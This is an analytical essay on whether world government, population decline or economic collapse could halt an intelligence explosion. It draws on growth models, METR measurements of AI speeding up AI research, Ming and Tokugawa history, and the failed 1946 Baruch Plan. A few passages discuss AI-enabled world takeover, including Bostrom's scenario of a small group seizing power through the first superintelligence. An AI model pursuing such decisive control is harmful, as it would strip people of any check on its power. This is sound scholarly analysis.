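# What could stop an intelligence explosion: world government, population decline and economic collapse

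## What an intelligence explosion is and what could stop it from outside

An intelligence explosion is self-reinforcing growth in the capability of artificial intelligence (AI). AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the research faster, so progress speeds up without additional human effort. Much of the dispute over the idea has concerned the research itself, mainly whether good ideas would run out before the process got going. But AI research also depends on things researchers do not control, including government permission, a supply of skilled people to do the research and make the chips, and money from investors. A world government or a global ban could withdraw permission, a long fall in population could leave too few skilled people, and a severe slump could cut off investment.

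World government, population decline or economic collapse would be a *stopper* if it halted progress before progress became self-sustaining. A stopper prevents an intelligence explosion for as long as it lasts, while a weaker check only delays one.

### Good's argument

In a 1965 article, the statistician I. J. Good wrote that "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make". He meant a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good reasoned, such a machine could design a better machine than any person could, that machine could design a still better one, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

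The philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, broke the argument into three premises. The first is that there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human. The second is that, if there is, there will soon be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human. The third is that, if that happens, there will soon be AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Chalmers allowed centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others. The explosion depends on the third premise, which assumes that each gain in intelligence leads to at least a proportional gain in the next machine. A machine 10% more intelligent than its predecessor should therefore design one at least 10% more intelligent than itself.

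Chalmers also describes a variant, the "speed explosion", which Eliezer Yudkowsky put in numbers in 1996. If computing speed doubles with every two years of researchers' work, and the researchers are themselves programs running on the computers, then the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the next takes six months, and the whole infinite series takes four years.

Good's argument does not establish how quickly machines would improve, though. If each machine designed a better successor but each design took twice as long as the one before, the improvements would continue forever without an explosion.

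### When research speeds itself up

Economists relate new knowledge to research effort with an equation, the idea production function:

dA/dt = R^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the stock of knowledge. For AI, A can be thought of as the quality of the methods, meaning how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of computation. The term dA/dt is the speed at which A grows, and R is research effort, whoever or whatever supplies it. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. At λ = 1, twice the effort yields twice the new knowledge. Below 1, it yields less than twice as much, because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 0, a fixed effort improves A by the same percentage every year. At any higher value, that percentage shrinks as A grows.

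Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, R^λ × A^(−β). While people do the research, R grows at the pace of hiring, and A^(−β) falls as A rises. Steady progress therefore requires a steadily growing number of researchers. If R stays level, knowledge still accumulates, but the yearly percentage gain falls. If the number of researchers shrinks, it falls faster.

If AI does the research, better methods allow the same chips to run more AI researchers, or smarter ones, so R grows with A. In the simplest case the two are proportional. Substituting A for R turns the growth rate into A^λ × A^(−β), which is A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as A rises, and each gain in knowledge makes the next one come sooner. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls. The ratio λ/β is called the returns to research, or *r*, and growth speeds up only when it is above 1.

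Two invented cases show how much r matters. In both, A is doubling every twelve months when AI takes over the research. In the first, λ = 1 and β = 0.5, so r = 2, and each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by about 1.41. In the second, λ = 0.5 and β = 1, so r = 0.5, and each doubling multiplies the growth rate by about 0.71.

| Doubling of A | Time taken at r = 2 | Time taken at r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
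| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 8.5 months | 17 months |
| Third | 6 months | 24 months |
| Fifth | 3 months | 4 years |
| Tenth | 16 days | 23 years |
| All ten (about a thousandfold) | 3.3 years | 75 years |

If r were exactly 1, every doubling would take a year and the thousandfold gain would take ten years. Yudkowsky's series is the extreme case where λ = 1 and β = 0, in which ideas never get harder to find. All of these cases assume that R keeps pace with A. That is doubtful, because research needs compute to run experiments as well as researchers to think of them.

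### Limits inside the process

The philosopher Thorstad (2024) makes the most thorough case against the growth assumption in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence and asks why they should then rapidly surpass it. Part of his answer is that sustained accelerating growth over several orders of magnitude is an extraordinary claim and needs extraordinary evidence, and the rest concerns the mechanisms of growth.

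Ideas get harder to find as research proceeds. American regulators approved over forty drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s, after adjustment for inflation. Chipmakers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip from 1971 to 2014 only by adding labour and capital, as the productivity of their research fell eighteenfold. Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same problem, because ideas become harder to find no matter who is looking for them. Bottlenecks also limit how much a process can speed up. If nine-tenths of its steps become instantaneous and the last tenth does not speed up, the whole process runs only ten times faster. Hardware is also approaching physical limits, with transistors only about ten times the diameter of an atom. Intelligence also seems to grow more slowly than hardware improves. Between 1972 and 2022 the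 number of transistors in the best circuits rose about 33 million times, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

Most of this fits into the equation. Depletion is β, and bottlenecks and weak returns from hardware make R lag behind A, which raises the value that r must reach. So diminishing returns alone do not rule out an explosion, since the left-hand column of the table also has them. Some of the evidence is also weaker than it looks. Thorstad cites work in which exponentially growing compute produced only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, but those ratings are logarithmic, so a steady rise in points is an exponential rise in the odds of winning.

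Thorstad's better point is that r need not stay where it starts. Chalmers defends the claim of proportion with the example of Alan Turing, who was not very different from an average human and yet designed the computer. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the dawn of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. Fast growth in the past is a poor guide to whether growth will stay fast forever. In a well-known 1960 model that extrapolated the accelerating growth of world population, the number of people became infinite in 2026, but growth slowed instead. An AI research process could likewise start above the threshold and fall below it without a ban or an economic slump.

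### Checks from outside

Chalmers qualifies each premise with "absent defeaters". He defines a defeater as anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. He names disasters, disinclination and active prevention. A nuclear war might set technology far back, or people might decide that the outcome would be bad and forbid the research. His definition is narrower than "whatever prevents the explosion", a definition that would make the argument empty. An r below 1 is not a defeater, because it means the systems never had the capacity.

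A ban is a form of active prevention and usually results from disinclination. Population decline and economic collapse are harder to classify. Chalmers divides defeaters into motivational ones, where the will is lacking, and situational ones, where circumstances are unfavourable, and both belong in the second group. But he concedes that there is no sharp line between circumstances that block a capacity and circumstances that mean it never existed, and says a shortage of resources could count as either. A financial crash that leaves a laboratory without chips is an outside check, while a steady rise in the cost of each generation of chips until nobody can afford the next is closer to Thorstad's limits.

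The novelist Vernor Vinge, who introduced the term "singularity" for an event of this kind, also blurred the line between internal and outside causes. In his talk *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007), he still thought the singularity was the most likely outcome barring catastrophe, but he described an alternative that begins with an "Age of Failed Dreams", in which nobody ever learns to write the necessary software. Large automation projects collapse, and customers stop wanting hardware they cannot exploit. Manufacturers lengthen their schedules, and chips stop improving even though no physical barrier prevents it. In this scenario, the internal failure to write the software leads to a loss of demand, which then stops hardware progress.

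Vinge then described three long-term futures without a singularity. In "A Return to MADness", the nuclear standoff of the Cold War returns (MAD stands for mutual assured destruction) and may end civilisation in an afternoon. In "The Golden Age", population declines peacefully and everyone comes to have a high standard of living. In "The Wheel of Time", disasters repeatedly knock civilisation down, and it recovers each time. He found the Wheel much more plausible than the Golden Age. In all three, software failure has already prevented the singularity before any decline in population or the economy. Vinge gave no evidence in the talk on whether a smaller population or a poorer economy could itself prevent one.

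All three stoppers act on R in the equation. A ban limits the compute people may use and the research they may do, so it can hold down the effort of both human and AI researchers. Depopulation removes human researchers and the engineers who make the chips. A slump removes the money that pays for both people and compute. None of them changes λ or β, and none ordinarily reduces A, because the methods already discovered stay in papers, in code and in engineers' heads. When the stopper lifts, research resumes from where it stood, so outside checks tend to delay an intelligence explosion. Halting one requires a check that lasts or one that destroys knowledge.

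Three questions decide how much any such check is worth.

If λ is below 1, cutting research effort R slows progress less than proportionally. With λ at 0.5, halving R reduces the growth rate by only about 30%, and slowing progress to a tenth of its pace would require removing 99% of the effort. With λ at 1, it would still require removing 90%.

How well an outside check works depends on how much of the world it covers. When one laboratory discovers a method, any other laboratory that learns of it can use it. If a check covers most countries but misses a capable one, that country will therefore set the pace.

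How long a shock lasts matters most once AI does the research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper co-written by the philosopher Will MacAskill, estimates that total human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while AI research effort grows by a factor of about 25 a year. That factor is the product of a 2.5-fold increase in compute for running models and a tenfold gain in their efficiency. If those rates held, a shock that cut AI research effort to one twenty-fifth and then passed would set it back by one year.

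### How close the process is

The best-known gauge of progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. It times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, runs AI models on the same tasks, and fits a curve to find each model's time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. For GPT-5, which METR added to its chart in August 2025, the horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. By May 2026, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks could no longer reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR introduced much longer and more open-ended tasks in November, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported rapid improvement that is also getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*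 (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that horizons on the original chart doubled every four months, which is an eightfold increase in a year, and that some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

Thorstad objected in 2024 that nobody had offered a plausible measure of machine performance that grows exponentially. The time horizon is now a fair candidate, though its scale is uneven. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 models and found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The trend looks more reliable than any single estimate of the horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times changed the doubling time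 by less than 10%, while a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

A model with an eight-hour horizon can still fail at eight-hour jobs. METR compares models with newcomers who lack a regular employee's background, on tasks much cleaner than most paid work. Models do worse on messier work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that when the research group Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own office, none met the standard the group expects of staff. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that horizons extrapolated from benchmarks, at 80% reliability, are 33 times longer than the ones OpenAI measures on its internal work and 41 times longer than Google's.

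The work that matters most for an intelligence explosion is AI research, and there is direct evidence on whether AI speeds it up. METR staff spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, looking at internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace and that growth in training compute does not explain the change. They tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D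 Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative.

Doubling the overall pace of progress requires researchers to become much more than twice as productive. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that capability grows through both better methods and more training compute, so if compute growth has not sped up, methods must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must become four to nine times as productive, the square of the speed-up in methods. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the estimate to perhaps ten times. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, calls this very uncertain, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally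 put their own speed-up at about twelve times. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) found a much smaller speed-up in a small experiment. People using Anthropic's Fable 5 to speed up a training script needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with the older Opus 4.6. The experiment covered only one task and compared two models, so it does not measure the speed-up over working without AI.

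So R already contains a good deal of A. The loop has not closed, because people still choose what to investigate and judge what the results are worth, and models are weakest at these tasks. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, though the newest models were "borderline above the bar" and those from a year earlier were clearly below it, according to Newsroom America. However, the evaluators at Anthropic saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This makes it harder to count on diminishing returns arriving first, but it does not answer Thorstad, whose doubts concern many orders of magnitude rather than one year. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads the assessment as meaning that full recursive self-improvement (RSI) may be less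 than a year away on a naive extrapolation, but adds that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear.

Even if that date is several years too early, a check has to act before the loop closes, for two reasons. First, once AI can do the research alone, a shortage of human researchers no longer lowers R very much, so population decline loses most of its effect as a check. Second, if r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, which leaves less time to act. In the left-hand column of the table, the first six doublings take three years and the next four take less than four months. If a treaty took a year to negotiate, one doubling would occur during the talks if they opened at the start, but the treaty would come too late if they opened in the third year. A credit crisis can cut spending on chips within a few months, while a fall in births that begins now will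 not reduce the number of researchers until the late 2040s.

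## Ming China, Tokugawa Japan and whether a world government would halt innovation

A ban can take effect far faster than a fall in births, since it needs only an order that people obey, but a government can forbid research only in places it controls. Writers who think a world government could stop technological progress often cite fifteenth-century China, whose rulers turned away from long-distance seafaring, and seventeenth-century Japan, whose rulers turned away from firearms and cut off most contact with Europe. Other countries kept both technologies.

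### The end of the Ming voyages

Between 1405 and 1433 the Ming dynasty sent seven fleets into the Indian Ocean under Zheng He, a Muslim eunuch in the emperor's service. The first had 317 ships, according to the textbook account *Zheng He's Voyages*, and each expedition carried between 20,000 and 32,000 men. The fleets called at ports from Vietnam to India, and some went on to East Africa. The China Project's *The last voyage of famed Chinese admiral Zheng He* reports that Ming records list orders for well over a thousand ocean-going vessels.

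A quarrel over money ended the voyages. The Yongle emperor, who launched them, was also building a new capital at Beijing, rebuilding the Grand Canal and fighting the Mongols. His civil officials had to fund the fleets, but the goods that came home went into treasuries controlled by palace eunuchs, so the officials lost money on every voyage. In 1421 lightning set fire to three halls of the new palace. The emperor took this as a warning from Heaven and invited criticism, and officials used the chance to attack the voyages. He suspended them, then ordered another in 1424, a few months before he died. His son cancelled the voyages again, and his grandson sent out the last fleet in 1431. When the grandson died in 1435, the throne passed to a boy of eight, and the officials took charge. They abolished the fleet's command, moved its men to river transport, and broke up the ships or converted them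 into boats that could not sail the deep sea.

The state never resumed the voyages. Smugglers kept trading overseas despite the ban on private voyages that the dynasty's founder had imposed in 1371, and the government partly legalised the trade in 1567. No foreign power forced China to rebuild its navy until Britain won the Opium War of 1839–42. China began building steam warships in the 1860s, more than four centuries after Zheng He's last voyage.

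The Ming case is an imperfect precedent for banning an invention, because the officials mainly cancelled an expensive state programme. The Ming also had a dangerous rival. The Mongols captured an emperor in 1449, but they fought on horseback, and ocean-going ships were no use against them. Rivalry pushes a state to keep the technologies that matter in that contest, and it may even draw money away from other technologies. Countries competing in AI today would put far more pressure on one another to keep developing it than the Mongols put on China to keep its navy.

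### Tokugawa Japan

Portuguese traders brought matchlock guns to Japan in 1543, during a long civil war. Japanese smiths were soon making them in large numbers, and gunners helped win the battles that united the country. Tokugawa Ieyasu won the final struggle for power and became shogun, or military ruler, in 1603, and his family ruled until the 1860s. Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), the book that made the case famous, describes how the Tokugawa then restricted gunmaking. They concentrated it in a few places, made smiths get permission before filling an order, approved few orders except their own, and eventually ordered few guns themselves.

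In the 1630s the shogunate also cut most foreign ties. It forbade Japanese people to travel abroad, on pain of death, and in 1639 it expelled the Portuguese, whose missionaries it regarded as a political threat. From 1641 the Dutch were the only Europeans allowed to trade, on a small artificial island in Nagasaki harbour.

These restrictions lasted a little over two centuries. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with four warships, two of them steamers. He came back the next year with a larger squadron, and the shogunate, unable to fight it, signed a treaty opening two ports. By 1868 the domains of Satsuma and Chōshū, armed with imported rifles, had led the overthrow of the shogunate, and the new government built a Western-style army.

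Historians dispute how much Japan gave up. The shogun and the regional lords kept arsenals, and farmers kept large numbers of guns to drive off boar and deer. Peace is a simpler explanation than policy for why the guns did not improve, since Japan had hardly anyone to fight after the 1630s. "Closed country" is also an exaggeration. Chinese merchants traded at Nagasaki, Japan dealt regularly with Korea and the Ryukyu kingdom, and from 1720 the shogunate admitted Western books that did not deal with Christianity. The historian Ronald Toby argued in the 1980s that the shoguns were managing foreign relations and had never meant to end them. The restrictions were therefore milder than the popular story suggests. In the idea production function, they cut research effort R but left most of the existing knowledge A in place, which helps explain how Japan could rearm within a generation.

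### A ruler with no outside

The argument from these histories to world government has four steps.

1. A new technology can cost a ruler money or threaten the ruler's position, so rulers sometimes want to stop it.
2. A ruler without strong rivals at home can do so.
3. Other countries keep the technology and improve it, and eventually one of them is strong enough to force its return, as Britain did in China and the United States did in Japan.
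4. A world government would have no other countries to fear, so nothing would force it to lift a ban.

Inventors and explorers also benefit from a divided world, because if one ruler turns them away, they can try another. The king of Portugal refused to pay for Columbus's voyage, but the rulers of Spain later agreed to.

In *Why safety is not safe*, the blogger RWallace (2009) uses Zheng He's fleets to argue that when one civilisation faltered in the past, another carried on, but that globalisation may soon leave no outside civilisation to start a recovery. RWallace thinks political disunity saved Europe, but admits there is no consensus on why China turned back. Some writers have blamed flat terrain, which made China easy to unite, and others have blamed the central control that rice irrigation required.

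Much of the dispute is about whether China stagnated at all. CCTV's *Connection to the history of Late Imperial China* (2005), a short summary by China's state broadcaster, credits the historians John Fairbank and Joseph Needham with popularizing the stagnation story in the 1950s and reports that most current historians question it. Chinese ships dominated trade in Southeast Asia until the nineteenth century, and a Chinese junk, the *Keying*, sailed to the United States and England between 1846 and 1848. This is weak evidence against stagnation, because a country can have a busy merchant fleet while making slow technical progress, and steamships were already in use when the *Keying* sailed. Kenneth Pomeranz's *The Great Divergence* (2000) makes a stronger case. It argues that the richest parts of China were about as prosperous as England until around 1800, and that England then pulled ahead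 largely because of coal and its access to the Americas. If Pomeranz is right, unity did not hold China back for most of the period in question.

Disunity was not enough to produce rapid progress. Eighteenth-century India contained many competing states but did not industrialise. China's record is ambiguous, since gunpowder weapons and the magnetic compass came into use under the Song dynasty, which governed most of the country but had powerful neighbours to the north.

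So the histories support the third step much better than the fourth. Outsiders ended both policies, but no state has ever been without outsiders, so we can only extrapolate what such a state would do. Pressure to lift a ban can also come from inside. Ming policy on the voyages changed five times between 1421 and 1435, usually because a new emperor had taken over. A world government would have successions too, and a single ruler who wanted AI could restart the research.

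### Singletons and stable stagnation

The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized the idea of a world without outsiders in *What is a Singleton?* (2005), which defines a *singleton* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a sufficiently powerful machine, or even a moral code that everyone followed and enforced. A world government would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies within reach.

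Bostrom writes that when a single state stagnates today, competitors may overtake or invade it, its people may emigrate, foreign technology filters in, and the example of richer societies encourages reform. None of this would happen in a bad singleton. He thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, but he gives no date and does not predict a bad one. A good singleton might keep a variety of societies as a precaution.

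Bostrom's earlier paper *Existential Risks* (2002) describes a scenario in which a fundamentalist religious or ecological movement comes to dominate the world, protects itself from revolt through surveillance or mind control, and permanently halts technological progress. Bostrom classed this as a "crunch", his term for futures in which humanity survives but never develops much further. He judged crunches as a group much less probable than sudden disasters that cause extinction.

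The economist Bryan Caplan gives a reason why such a government might want to stagnate. In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), he argues that the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century ended because new leaders who had lost faith in them softened them. Those leaders had lost faith partly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. Caplan does not blame unworkable policies, since Stalin and Mao were secure in power while millions starved. A regime can shut out comparisons with freer countries by becoming a hermit state, but then it cannot borrow ideas, falls behind, and its neighbours eventually overwhelm it.

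A totalitarian world government would escape this dilemma because it could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Caplan thinks stagnation would make it safer, since "avoid all change" is an easier rule to follow than one against only the changes that endanger the regime. The argument also holds for several states, as long as none of them is dynamic. In George Orwell's *1984*, three totalitarian powers share the world, and each needs only to keep pace with two others that are also stagnant.

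Caplan estimated the risk that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and then last for a thousand years or more.

| Condition | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
| None (his overall estimate) | 5% |
| The number of countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |
| Cheap, accurate genetic screening for personality, with parents free to choose | 3% |
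| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10% |

He offers these figures as guesses to make disagreement clearer. They do not quite fit his statement that world government seems likely to emerge gradually over a few centuries, because a 25% risk under a single world state and a 5% overall risk imply at most a 20% chance of such a state. The figures also measure the risk of totalitarianism. The chance that a world government would halt AI research could be higher or lower, since a democratic one might ban the research out of caution and a totalitarian one might pursue it.

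In *Will World Government Rot?*, the economist Robin Hanson (2021) describes how innovation could fade without anybody forbidding it. He observes that large software systems and legal codes grow more tangled with age until they are very hard to change, and that industries with few firms innovate less than industries with many. He also blames strict, globally coordinated regulation for much of the rise in the cost of nuclear power. Hanson leaves open whether global governance might decay in the same way, and he counts the promotion of innovation among the benefits of large-scale government. Even if he is right to worry, such decay would probably take decades or longer, which is too slow to stop an intelligence explosion whose feedback loop may close within a few years.

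In a later essay, *Stasis is illiberal*, Hanson proposes that elites tolerate innovation because of rivalry between nations. Ruling groups would like to suppress competitors in commerce, religion and politics, but countries that let them do so visibly fall behind. In the essay, this pressure disappears because a shrinking population halts innovation everywhere. A world government could also remove it, and Hanson calls such a government "pretty likely eventually" in *Beware Competent World Govt*.

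### Whether a world government would want AI

This shows at most that a world government could keep a ban in place. It might equally decide to build the technology. Caplan himself points out that totalitarian methods work well for goals that a state can reach by mobilising resources, citing how quickly Stalin acquired nuclear weapons. A world government could put every large data centre to work on one programme. It might also duplicate less research than competing laboratories do, which would raise λ in the idea production function.

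Unlike Stalin, who had an American bomb to match, a world government would have no rival to push it to innovate, but it would still want technology that helped it stay in power. Caplan most fears technologies that solve the problem of succession, such as brain scans that expose closet sceptics or life extension for leaders. Even in *1984*, where science has almost stopped, the state still pays for research into reading minds.

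AI may be better suited to the purpose than any of these. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, points out that AI systems need not age or die, and that people could copy them, and reset them if their goals began to drift. Assadi argues that a civilisation that left its important decisions and law enforcement to such systems might therefore keep its values fixed indefinitely. A regime that wanted to last forever would have a strong reason to develop AI first and forbid change afterwards.

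A government founded to control dangerous inventions might face the same temptation. In 2019 Bostrom wrote that "comprehensive surveillance and global governance" would protect civilisation against many kinds of vulnerability. One such vulnerability is a biological technology with which a single malicious user could kill billions of people. Watching everyone closely enough to prevent that would probably require a great deal of AI.

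Assadi describes what he calls an evolutionary future, in which competition drives the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is farming, which spread because farmers could feed more people and take land from hunter-gatherers, even though early farmers were sicker and worse fed. He claims only that a world government would make it possible to prevent such an outcome, by banning practices that give a competitive advantage. The government would also have to last, and even one that survived a million years before breaking up would have ruled for a small part of the time that Earth can support life.

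He names two other conditions that could free people from competitive pressure. One is strong coordination among separate states, such as a treaty on AI. The other is a defensive advantage so large that a society can ignore its competitors, as the hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands could before ships reached them. Tokugawa Japan seems to fit the second condition better than world government. The sea protected it while it neglected its guns, until steamships removed much of that protection. No comparable barrier protects a country that gives up AI today.

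If competition is certain to decide the future when all three conditions are missing, the probability of an evolutionary future is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no defensive advantage, given neither of the others).

Assadi assigns no values to the three factors. With invented values of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7, their product is about 0.39. Anyone confident that humanity could decide to stop AI must think at least one of the factors is small, and the first is close to 1 on the timescale of current AI progress.

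### Routes to a world government, and their timing

The voluntary route to world government is slow. Caplan's model is the European Union, whose members he judged to be perhaps halfway to a regional government by 2008, more than sixty years after the Second World War. Trading blocs elsewhere might copy it and eventually merge, or a global environmental agency might gradually take over national economic policy. He thought world government was hardly a realistic threat when he wrote, partly because countries were still splitting up.

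Assadi adds that national elites already converge on many questions without a central authority, citing the similar rules on human cloning in very different countries. That is a real case of broad restraint, but a country that forgoes cloning gives up little wealth or military power. International bodies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency can offer or withhold help but cannot compel states by force. He warns against assuming that a world government must grow out of such bodies, because a new ideology could spread unexpectedly. In the year 600, someone wondering who might unite the Middle East would have thought of Persia and Byzantium and missed the rise of Islam, though the Arab conquests still took decades.

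World conquest could be quicker, and Assadi's main mechanism for it is uneven growth between countries. The Industrial Revolution raised Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%. A similar jump from 15%, roughly the share he gives for China or the United States, might take a country to 95%. Nuclear weapons could still let a much poorer country hold out, but a new weapon or a defence against nuclear missiles could make conquest possible even without a change in relative wealth.

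The most obvious source of such a jump is AI. Bostrom considers a singleton a plausible result if one agency gains a decisive lead through a breakthrough in AI or molecular nanotechnology, because it could then stop others from catching up. His 2002 paper describes a small group taking over the world by controlling the first superintelligence. Caplan disagrees because he thinks modern communications make it very unlikely that the leader could keep a breakthrough to itself for long enough. Assadi leaves the question open, since several countries might accelerate at nearly the same time.

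This route gives little support to the idea that a world government would stop an intelligence explosion. If Caplan is right, AI won't produce a world government. If Bostrom is right, it may, but only after one AI project has pulled far ahead, most likely through the self-reinforcing progress that the government was supposed to prevent. The new rulers could forbid everyone else's research but would have good reason to continue their own. In one narrow exception, a country might gain enough from AI to dominate the world while people were still doing the essential research, and then give up the technology that had brought it to power.

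The remaining fast route to a world government is a catastrophe. Bostrom notes that the League of Nations and the United Nations both grew out of world wars, and suggests that a war fought with weapons of mass destruction could build support for a stronger body. But neither organization gained the power to overrule the leading states, and even after Hiroshima, governments failed to agree to put atomic energy under international control.

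## The Baruch Plan of 1946 and the control of nuclear technology

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed the Baruch Plan. It offered to give up its bombs if other countries would accept a single international body with power over atomic energy in every country. This was less than world government, because the body would have had power in only one field. The plan failed, but no government has made a more serious attempt to put a powerful technology under one world authority.

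### A monopoly in place of inspectors

In January 1946 a State Department committee under Dean Acheson asked five consultants to draft a plan. David Lilienthal, head of a public power agency, chaired the group. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, was its leading technical expert.

Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, concluded unanimously that outlawing the bomb and sending inspectors to check compliance would fail. Peaceful and military work share most of the steps from the mine to the weapon, so an inspector who finds a uranium plant has to work out what its owner intends. Guarding one large enrichment plant against theft would take about 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments. Able scientists would not want such dreary work. Inspectors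 who did no research would also fall behind, and would not know to look for a factory that used a principle they had never heard of. Each country would also suspect its rivals of cheating, which would give it a reason to cheat too.

The consultants proposed that an Atomic Development Authority should control the dangerous activities. It would own and run the uranium mines and the plants that made bomb material, and do the research on explosives. Countries could still operate research reactors and power stations under licence. Any country that mined uranium for itself would be breaking the rules, so nobody would need to judge its intentions. The Authority would also spread its plants among countries, so that if the scheme collapsed and governments seized the plants on their soil, none would be far ahead.

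The plan depended on controlling uranium, the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction. According to Summerscales's *The Race to Nonproliferation* (2026), experts in 1946 thought good ore was rare, but by the 1950s prospectors had found so much more that controlling the mines was no longer practical. The consultants also hoped to treat reactor fuel so that it would be useless for bombs, which turned out to be impossible. Even if governments had adopted the plan, it would have needed major revision within a decade. Proposals to control AI through advanced chips likewise depend on one input staying scarce and easy to track.

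### The negotiations

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, a body of twelve countries. Baruch kept the Authority but loosened its hold on mining, and he added punishments. His speech of 14 June 1946, reprinted in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), dealt at length with the veto that each of the five great powers held in the Security Council. He said, "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements," because a country that seized an Authority plant might need twelve months or less to build a bomb, while one starting from nothing might need several years. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only when the system of control was working.

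Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would sign a ban, destroy every bomb within three months of the ban taking effect, and then work out how to enforce it. Each government would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would remain. The United States would have lost its bombs before it had any way to check whether the Soviet Union was building its own.

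Neither side changed its position much over the next six months. In October a Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his government wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control, according to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. But the Soviet public position softened a little. Cables described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that in November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection, though under the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Time's *The Inflexibles* reported that some of America's allies, Britain, Canada and the Netherlands, had complained behind the scenes about American rigidity.

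Baruch pressed for a vote before the end of the year and got one on 30 December. Ten countries voted in favour, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, called it a historic agreement in which the veto over punishments was the only major point of difference. But the plan still had to pass the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it. Talks continued into 1948 without result, and in August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first bomb.

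### Why the plan failed

The veto was less important than the delegates made it sound in their speeches. Henry Wallace, the American secretary of commerce, pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the other countries could take whatever action they thought necessary, including war, whatever the voting rules.

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, find deeper obstacles, one of which was the order of the steps. Baruch's plan began with a survey of the world's uranium, including the Soviet Union's. Wallace observed that the Soviets had only two bargaining cards, American ignorance of their research and American ignorance of their uranium, and that the plan asked them to give up both before the United States gave up anything. The order the Soviets proposed would have put the risk on the Americans instead. Inspection raised a similar problem, because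 inspectors with enough access to reassure Washington would also have learned the locations of targets for American bombers.

Neither government wanted an agreement badly enough to take these risks. Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin "would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb". Many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, thought the Soviet Union lacked the industry and the high-grade uranium to catch up soon.

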